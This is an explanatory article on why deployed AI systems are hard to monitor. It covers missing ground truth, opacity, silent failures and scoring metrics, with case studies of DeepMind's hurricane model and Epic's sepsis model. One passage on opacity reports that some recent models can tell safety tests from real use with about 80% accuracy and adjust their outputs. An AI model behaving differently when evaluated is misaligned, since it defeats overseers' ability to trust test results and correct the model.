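# Why AI systems are hard to assess after deployment

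## What it takes to notice that a deployed system falls short

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system after an organisation has put it to use. These systems range from simple formulas that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers usually test a system before release with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Finding that out requires examining the system in use, which is difficult. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 claims for unemployment benefit as fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him (Raji,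 Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*).

### A shortfall is a comparison

A deployed system falls short when it performs below a stated or reasonable expectation. To establish that it has, somebody must compare the expectation, a record of the system's outputs, and a record of the correct outputs, which engineers call ground truth. All three are often missing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists absent performance baselines, fragmented logs and a lack of ground truth among practitioners' complaints.

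The performance to expect of a system is hard to define. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions and find problems with each. Fitness for the intended use fails because some intended uses are impossible. The vendor's own performance claims may be too weak for the problem at hand. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is so broad that it includes ethical objections that have little to do with performance. But without an agreed threshold, a measurement has no consequences. For example, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

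If nobody stored last month's answers, nobody can check a user's complaint that they were better than today's. Asking the same question again does not settle it, because most language models can give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

The worst losses come when there is no ground truth to check a system against. In 2014 British immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, and voice recognition software was used to look for cheats. According to *We're Not Done Yet*, a collection of AI failures from the American research organisation MITRE, the government did not understand how high the software's error rate was, and poorly trained employees checked the flagged recordings. Britain cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. MITRE also describes agencies that handed their data to a vendor and forgot to keep some back for testing.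 At the British Post Office, false discrepancies in the Horizon accounting software led to the prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes audits that treated Horizon's output as the truth, so the system would always pass. Horizon was conventional software, but auditors of AI systems can make the same mistake.

A system that gets worse can be compared with its own past, and a sudden change in its outputs is a clue even before the correct answers are known. A system that was inadequate from the start may show no change over time, so only an outside standard will reveal the problem. MIDAS and the visa software seem to belong to this second group, although the published accounts do not track their error rates over time. Decline can also go unnoticed when the measure being tracked is a proxy, something easy to count that stands in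 for the quality people care about. In an experiment cited by Bajaj, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 across five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

### Three reasons why people cannot read a system

Ground truth would matter less if an engineer could open the system, find the faulty rule and predict the errors from it, but the system's opacity makes this difficult. The standard account of this opacity comes from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, which John Danaher explains in *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). Burrell distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of expertise, and by the scale and complexity of the system itself.

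Some deployed systems are hard to assess because their owners choose to keep them secret. Google conceals the details of its search ranking partly to keep them from competitors and partly because websites would exploit them. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a clearer case because there is little to hide. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it is a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess. It also predicts only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Trade-secret protection keeps reviewers from examining it, but a law could give them access.

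Most people could not understand a program's source code even if it were disclosed. Reading code is a specialist skill that a judge or a benefits officer may not have. Philosophical Disquisitions discusses slow but ordinary remedies, such as teaching programming in schools and training journalists to explain code in plain language.

Scale and complexity make these systems hard for specialists to assess too. A machine-learning system forms its own rules from examples, sometimes billions of them, and stores the result as many numerical weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people who understand how such a system works may still be unable to interrogate it because it has too many connections. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity,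 where experts cannot say why an input led to an output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the training data produced the weights. Training opacity arises because small changes in the data, even in their order, can lead to a different model. In monitoring, inference opacity makes a known error hard to explain, and training opacity makes it hard to predict where errors will occur. Explanation software helps a little by showing which inputs most influenced an answer, but MITRE notes that it does not show why they did.

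Rost thinks Burrell's list is now too short. Some recent models can tell a safety test from real use with close to 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs, so even full access to the weights might not reveal how they will behave once deployed. This seriously complicates testing, but it doesn't affect the simplest way around inscrutability, which is to ignore a model's workings and score its outputs in real use against the right answers.

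### What uptime and error codes leave out

The alarms that companies already use to monitor software can show that a system replied, but not whether the reply was correct. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's guidance for engineers, recommends tracking four signals: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how full the machines are. Companies also track uptime, the share of time during which a service responds. To count failures, engineers use the code that a web server attaches to every reply, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal failure. In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief that cited six non-existent cases invented by ChatGPT, and fabrications like these do not cause a server to return a 500. The problem predates chatbots, and Google's guidance already counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, one that it says only end-to-end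 tests can detect.

In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault in their software, which passed messages between users and language models. Sometimes two processes served the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, so whichever wrote last erased the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Every request returned the success code 200, and response times and error rates stayed normal. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were also measuring whether the model kept to its assigned character over a long exchange, and that score dropped when traffic was heavy.

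*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, while most of the system's 4,286 automatic code tests and other checks kept passing. In one, an error page got into stored data, and a language model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. The record covers one system with one operator and includes only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so it can't show how common they are. Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. But an incident becomes public only after somebody notices it, and failures that nobody has noticed yet appear in neither collection.

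Adding a verifier that checks the content of results can help a great deal. In a controlled experiment in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), systems without a verifier let through well-formed but wrong results 13.2% to 17.6% of the time. Adding one reduced this to zero for the kinds of fault the researchers had prepared. But a verifier needs something to check results against, and many kinds of work don't provide it.

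### Five ways in which right answers go missing

Domain complexity means features of the work, rather than the system, that make ground truth hard to obtain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, reports that correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable in live use. This difficulty can be divided further into five features, each of which can occur without the others.

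The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs may arrive late. A mortgage lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may have replaced its scoring model by then. The answers may also be in dispute. If two teachers give the same essay a B and a D, no further fact about the essay will show which is right. For some cases, the answers may be missing. An employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. This gap is a particular problem because the selection system creates it. When the system wrongly rejects a good candidate, the error does not appear in the data.

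Failures are also hard to notice when the events a system is meant to detect are rare. If a smoke alarm stays silent for ten years in a kitchen that never has a fire, its silence doesn't show whether it works. Pressing the test button shows only that the buzzer works, so the alarm might still fail to detect smoke. Finally, people can prevent a predicted event by acting on the prediction, which makes a good prediction look wrong. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the ring road and drivers go another way, the jam never forms and the prediction counts as a false alarm. The same thing happens in a hospital when a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient, who then does not fall ill.

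These features are worth separating because a remedy for one does not help with another. Waiting long enough will show whether a borrower repays a mortgage, but it won't help anyone judge an essay. A lender can learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would have repaid by approving a small random share of them, if it is willing to accept the losses. Assessing rare events requires pooling records from many places. When using a system changes the outcome it predicts, its operators can try silent running, in which the system scores live cases but nobody sees the scores. This yields outcomes that the scores haven't influenced, but it also withholds warnings that might have done some good.

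### Scoring 1,000 invented cases

Once the right answers are known, a few standard measures summarise how the system's outputs compare with them. Suppose a bank's system checks 1,000 card payments, of which 50 are fraudulent, and flags 100 payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare, because a system that never flagged anything would classify 950 of the 1,000 payments correctly, or 95%, while this one classifies 930 correctly, or 93%.

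Of the two main measures, positive predictive value is easier to obtain. The bank can calculate it by investigating the 100 payments it flagged, which it would do anyway. To calculate sensitivity, it would also have to find the 10 frauds among the 900 payments it had no reason to investigate. A deployer may therefore know a lot about its system's false alarms but very little about the cases the system misses.

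Both figures depend on the bank's threshold for flagging a payment, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 50 fraudulent and 950 legitimate payments in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the fraudulent payment has the higher score in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Calibration is the agreement between the system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The system was well calibrated on its 100 flagged payments if it gave each a 40% chance of fraud, but badly overconfident if it gave each an 80% chance. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every score doesn't change their order.

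If fraud becomes rarer, at 10 payments in 1,000, and the system treats each kind of payment as before, it catches 8 of the 10 frauds and flags about 63 of the 990 legitimate payments. Sensitivity is still 80% and AUROC is unchanged, but positive predictive value drops from 40% to about 11%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and the cases it now handles. Many shifts do no harm, for instance when customers start shopping in a different currency and the error rates stay the same. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) therefore requires a monitor to detect the shifts that damage performance and raise few alarms over those that do not.

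### A grid of cases

Readability and checkability vary independently, and either one can make up for a lack of the other. People can score an opaque system if the right answers become known quickly, and they can inspect a simple system for bad rules even if the answers never become known. The grid sorts some real systems by both properties, with everyday examples in the remaining cells.

| | Right answers quick and agreed | Right answers late or missing | Right answers in dispute, or no single one |
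|---|---|---|---|
| Open and simple | Spam filter with written rules | Published checklist for loans | Published points scheme for essays |
| Simple but secret | Shop's private formula for daily sales | COMPAS | Sepsis model that the software company Epic sells to hospitals |
| Too complex to read | AI hurricane forecasts | Many medical and image models | Anthropic's Claude; OpenAI's GPT-4o and a long-running OpenAI model |

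Which row a system belongs in depends partly on who is examining it. The developer that wrote a secret formula can read it, but the deployer, the hospital or court that uses it, may have only the scores. The developer also has an advantage with systems in the bottom row, because it holds the weights and training records, but it cannot simply read from them why the model gave an answer.

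## Hurricane forecasting: an opaque model that is easy to check

Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext, is too complex for anyone to read, but anyone can check within days whether its forecasts were right. It is therefore a good test of whether opacity alone prevents assessment. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. It predicts a storm's strength well using a coarse grid of 28 kilometres, although meteorologists had thought this required a very fine grid because the processes that drive a storm's strength are small. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's summary of its August paper in *Nature*, describes the reason for this success as an open research question. The company has published the model's weights, so secrecy is not the obstacle to explaining it.

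### How to score a forecast

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its top wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the agency compares these forecasts with the "best track", its reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. The track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast centre and the best-track centre at the same hour. The strength error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots.

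The best track is an estimate. Analysts smooth out short wobbles in the hurricane's path, so the best track may place the eye 5 to 10 miles from its actual position at a given hour. Three-day forecast errors are several times larger, so this hardly affects the comparison.

An average error in miles depends on how difficult the storms were as well as on how good the forecasts were. To separate the two, the center also runs a deliberately simple program called CLIPER5. It predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and has no information about the present state of the atmosphere. Skill is the improvement over this baseline:

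skill = 1 − (model error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for 2025. For Atlantic forecasts three days ahead, DeepMind's average track error was 66.5 nautical miles and the baseline's was 293.5. DeepMind's skill was therefore 1 − 66.5/293.5 = 0.773, or 77%. The center's official forecasts had an average error of 81.4 nautical miles and a skill of 72%. All three averages cover the same 103 forecasts. If they didn't, a model that was unavailable during the hardest storms would look better than it was.

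Comparing forecasts with a baseline can reverse a conclusion drawn from their errors alone. In 2025 the average error of the center's five-day forecasts of storm strength in the Atlantic rose to 20.4 knots, from 13.6 knots over the previous five years, but their skill relative to the baseline improved from 32% to 46%. An unusually large share of the storms strengthened very fast, and the baseline's error rose even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. The comparison corrects only approximately for how hard a year's storms are to forecast. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% at five days.

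### DeepMind against the official forecasts

In 2026 DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, and their strength about equally well. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the combined results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% lower than the official ones, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The best predictor of strength was HCCA, a program that blends several models and corrects for their past biases. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's track forecasts were still ahead in mid-October.

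These figures are preliminary and come from a modest number of storms. The Atlantic season had 10 named storms, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The center finished verifying its 2025 forecasts at the end of March 2026, so it will probably not finish verifying the 2026 forecasts before spring 2027.

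The full results for 2025 are more mixed. The table gives average errors, in nautical miles for track and knots for strength.

| 2025 season | DeepMind | Official forecast | Baseline | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 293.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 428.8 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 230.9 | 87 |
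| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 403.7 | 49 |
| Atlantic strength, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.0 | 104 |
| Atlantic strength, 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 37.3 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific strength, 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 19.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific strength, 5 days | 16.7 | 14.2 | 24.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were 22% better than the official ones in the eastern Pacific and 3% worse in the Atlantic. Most of the storms in 2026 were in the Pacific, so the 30% figure may be partly due to where the storms formed.

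The center's forecasters can see the output of AI models, so comparing their forecasts with a model's does not pit unaided people against a machine. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says that in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters consult. They do not simply copy the best model, partly because they accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Officials cannot reverse an evacuation every six hours, and Brown says individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle". When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts shifted much more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error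 is therefore also a proxy for how useful a forecast is, though a far better one than most deployers have.

Three of the people who produce these statistics, Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez, are also co-authors of DeepMind's *Nature* paper. This matters less because outsiders can repeat the scoring. In a test that grew out of a graduate class project, a University at Albany team scored the model on 385 cyclones around the world between June 2022 and May 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). The model beat the US government's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters.

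The Albany team also found three faults: the model tends to underestimate storms' peak strength, its accuracy varies between oceans, and its range of possible outcomes is too narrow, which is a failure of calibration. Chalumeau and Renard (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which compared AI models with the leading European physics-based system. A DeepMind model gave better probabilities for a storm's location in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but the AI models still had weaknesses in predicting strength and in the spread of their predictions. Both teams could establish all of this without looking inside the networks.

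### Where the scores run out

Two seasons of forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the table come from at most eleven named storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors. A single unusual storm can therefore shift the average. The National Hurricane Center uses five years of forecasts to describe its own typical errors, partly because storms take different paths in different years. In El Niño years, for example, more of the forecasts can be for storms in the mid-latitude westerlies, where errors are larger, and 2026 had one of the strongest El Niños on record.

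Track scores also don't penalize a model for forecasting a storm after the real one has dissipated. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the center issued the forecast and at the hour the forecast was for.

Rapid strengthening is the most dangerous event to miss, because it leaves people on the coast little time to prepare. The center defines it as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, and they made up about 10% of the forecasts, an unusually high share. Because the event is rare, the center scores forecasts with the "critical success index", which divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Unlike accuracy, the index leaves out correct forecasts that nothing will happen. For the invented card payments in the previous section, it would be 40 ÷ (40 + 10 + 60), or 36%.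 The official forecasts did better than the models in the center's comparison for 2023 to 2025. The Albany team found DeepMind's model as reliable as the leading tools on rapid strengthening, with fewer false alarms.

A model that forecast past storms well may not do as well on a storm unlike any of them. ForecastWatch's *AI Models Struggle with Extreme Weather Events* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the strongest hurricanes from an AI weather model's training data to see whether it could still predict them. The model forecast weaker storms instead. Chalumeau and Renard are more optimistic, because the leading models in their test reproduced physical relationships well outside ordinary weather. Both results can be true, since an extreme storm may still resemble storms in the model's training data. Even the record-breaking Pacific season of 2026 had only three storms of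 the highest category, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), so settling the question with real storms will take time.

Finally, a score can show that a model is wrong without showing why. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model that predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but had negative skill on strength, meaning that a simple program based on past storms would have done better. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes how the centre's engineers trained a second system to predict and correct the model's errors instead of rebuilding the model. In tests on storms from 2025, this reduced the strength error by a factor of three. The engineers needed a good record of the errors, but they did not need to know which part of the network produced them. However, the second system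 learned from past errors, so it may fail if the errors change.

### Can a track record replace understanding?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a record like DeepMind's can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London argued that it can, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know how lithium works. They have also used plausible theories to justify treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concluded that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations, provided that people use the system only for the task they tested it on.

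WeatherNext supports London's point about theories. Meteorologists had a sensible explanation of why a coarse grid should predict hurricane strength badly, and a regulator who required a convincing mechanism before approving the model could have rejected it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more general argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a person may justifiably believe a simulation's result if the process behind it usually produces true results, even if nobody can follow every step. They offer four grounds for thinking a process is reliable: tests of the program and comparisons of its results with the world, agreement between different models, a history of success and failure, and expert judgement.

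An AI model's hurricane forecasts can be tested well against what storms actually do. Its track record is short but public, and experts compare it with other models every day. Agreement between models is a less useful check. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, so a forecaster who trusted DeepMind's model only when the older models agreed would have discounted the correct forecast.

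The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the opposing case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot be fully faithful to it, because a fully faithful explanation would be the model itself. She recommended building models that people can read, which is often possible without losing accuracy. In her example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret tool used by courts. People can also spot a mistyped entry or a foolish rule in a readable model.

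In the hospital records used in a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them intensive care. A readable model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers saw the danger. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate than the alternatives, but it might have learned the same rule without the researchers being able to see it. Its accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in the records really did survive more often. Those patients would have been harmed if a hospital had used the prediction to send them home.

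The strongest objection to relying on a track record is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome. This doesn't apply to hurricane tracks, because a forecast doesn't affect where a storm goes. The predicted track can be checked against the actual one no matter how people respond. The objection would apply to a model that predicted deaths from hurricanes, since warnings save lives.

Rudin's claim about accuracy does not fit hurricane forecasting either. It mainly concerns data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, while WeatherNext takes in the state of the whole atmosphere. CLIPER5 is simple enough to understand, but its three-day track error in the Atlantic was more than four times DeepMind's. The physics-based models are easier to interpret because engineers wrote their equations, but the best of them had an error of about 100 nautical miles, compared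 with 66.5 for DeepMind's. Rudin advises against using an opaque model when a readable one performs as well, but no readable model performs as well as DeepMind's here.

Rudin's worry about faulty inputs and unfamiliar conditions still applies. The center addresses it by keeping specialists who compare each forecast with live data from aircraft and satellites, which gives them evidence that does not depend on the model's past scores.

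London's condition also has to be met separately for each kind of forecast and each new version of a model. Forecasters had good reason to trust the European model on a storm's track but not on its strength. DeepMind put an updated model into use in October 2025 and went from 50 predictions at a time to 1,000 for the 2026 season, so part of the 2025 record comes from a system that has since changed. Forecasters can rerun a new version on old storms and score it on live ones within days. Hospitals had no such advantage with Epic's sepsis model, which was hard to assess even though it was a readable type of model.

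## The Epic sepsis model: when the right answer is disputed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse and shortness of breath, have many other causes. Epic Systems supplies the medical records software for 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It also offers hospitals a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the program produces a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

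Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. The program multiplies each fact in the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact, such as the patient's pulse or an order for antibiotics, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from past patients. "Penalised" means that the estimation method shrinks the weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Anyone with the list of weights could work out a patient's score on a calculator.

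The formula is proprietary, and outside researchers complained that it was opaque. But Epic maintained that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and its inputs, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), so secrecy was less of an obstacle for hospitals. A hospital that read the formula would have found antibiotic orders among the inputs, and might have wondered how useful an early warning could be once a doctor had started treatment. It could not have learned from the formula how many correct alerts depended on those orders. To find that out, researchers needed to know which patients had sepsis and when it began, and doctors disagree about how to decide either.

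### The first large outside test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis mainly from clinical signs and test results, and used an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
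| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Alerts were still somewhat informative, because only 5% of unflagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

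False alarms can also distress staff. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, told MedCity News about a patient whose lung disease caused shortness of breath and a rapid heart rate. Two or three times a day, the software alerted staff that the patient might have sepsis, and each time the nurses worried that they were failing the patient.

Epic and the Michigan researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the program flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic pointed out that the program would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers stressed that these were only 7% of the sepsis cases. The program also flagged 38 patients for each one of these. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long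 an examination takes and how much harm the delay would have done, neither of which an AUROC measures.

Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it would not have given earlier warnings. In a 2023 study described by TechTarget, clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

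Epic's stronger argument concerns the definition of sepsis. Its developers had identified cases from hospital billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic had made no mistake in its analysis, and said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. A model developed on such records predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". Both AUROCs may therefore be correct measurements of different things,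 but the Michigan figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to find sepsis before its doctors do.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three external studies of version 1 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, though these are patients for whom a hospital might particularly want help.

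### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

Even an AUROC of 0.63 may overstate how well the program predicts sepsis, because doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria for it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They calculated the AUROC using each patient's highest score before a cut-off, and repeated this with earlier cut-offs. To tell when a doctor had begun to act, they looked for orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

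| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Whether septic patients ever score higher, even after diagnosis |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | Whether they score higher before sepsis is official |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | Whether the score could alert a doctor who has not yet acted |

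With the earliest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. Alerts therefore did not help doctors identify patients with sepsis at the stage when a warning would have been most useful.

The decline is partly due to label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs include information that depends on the right answer. Suppose a patient has a score of 3 at noon. At one o'clock, a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs, so by two o'clock the score has risen to 13, triggering an alert. At three, the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. If an evaluation counts every score before three o'clock, the model gets credit for an hour's warning, even though the doctor acted an hour before the alert.

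In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a doctor placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Half of the antibiotic orders came at least 55 minutes before that point. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a blood culture order. When they counted only scores from before an order for fluids, it was 0.61, hardly changed from its value with no scores excluded. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern fits the idea that the score was picking up their suspicions.

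Another possible explanation is that the record contains less information earlier in a hospital stay, so any model would do worse. At the time of the first treatment order, the typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This was a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the Epic model's decline may have been unrelated to leakage. The comparison is rough, because the models also differ in other ways. The cause makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to use the alerts, because before doctors acted, the score did not separate patients who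 would develop sepsis from those who would not.

### What the scores for version 2 measure

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it the following year. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also defined sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, instead of billing codes, and allowed hospitals to retrain the model on their own patients. The new model is harder to interpret than the old formula but predicts sepsis better. When Patel and colleagues published their results, Epic told TechTarget in a statement that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

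Three studies give very different AUROCs for version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that were already using the model's alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran the model silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used silent scores from 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area.

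| AUROC | Study | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 to 0.92 | Wong and colleagues | Do patients who go on to develop sepsis reach higher scores beforehand than other patients? |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Wong and colleagues | Do they reach higher scores before doctors act? |
| 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 | Dutta and colleagues | How much does the result depend on the definition of sepsis? |
| 0.86 | Tuttle and colleagues, per hospitalisation | Does the model pick out the right patients at some point in their stay? |
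| 0.62 | Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | Does a patient's current score show whether sepsis will start in the next eight hours? |
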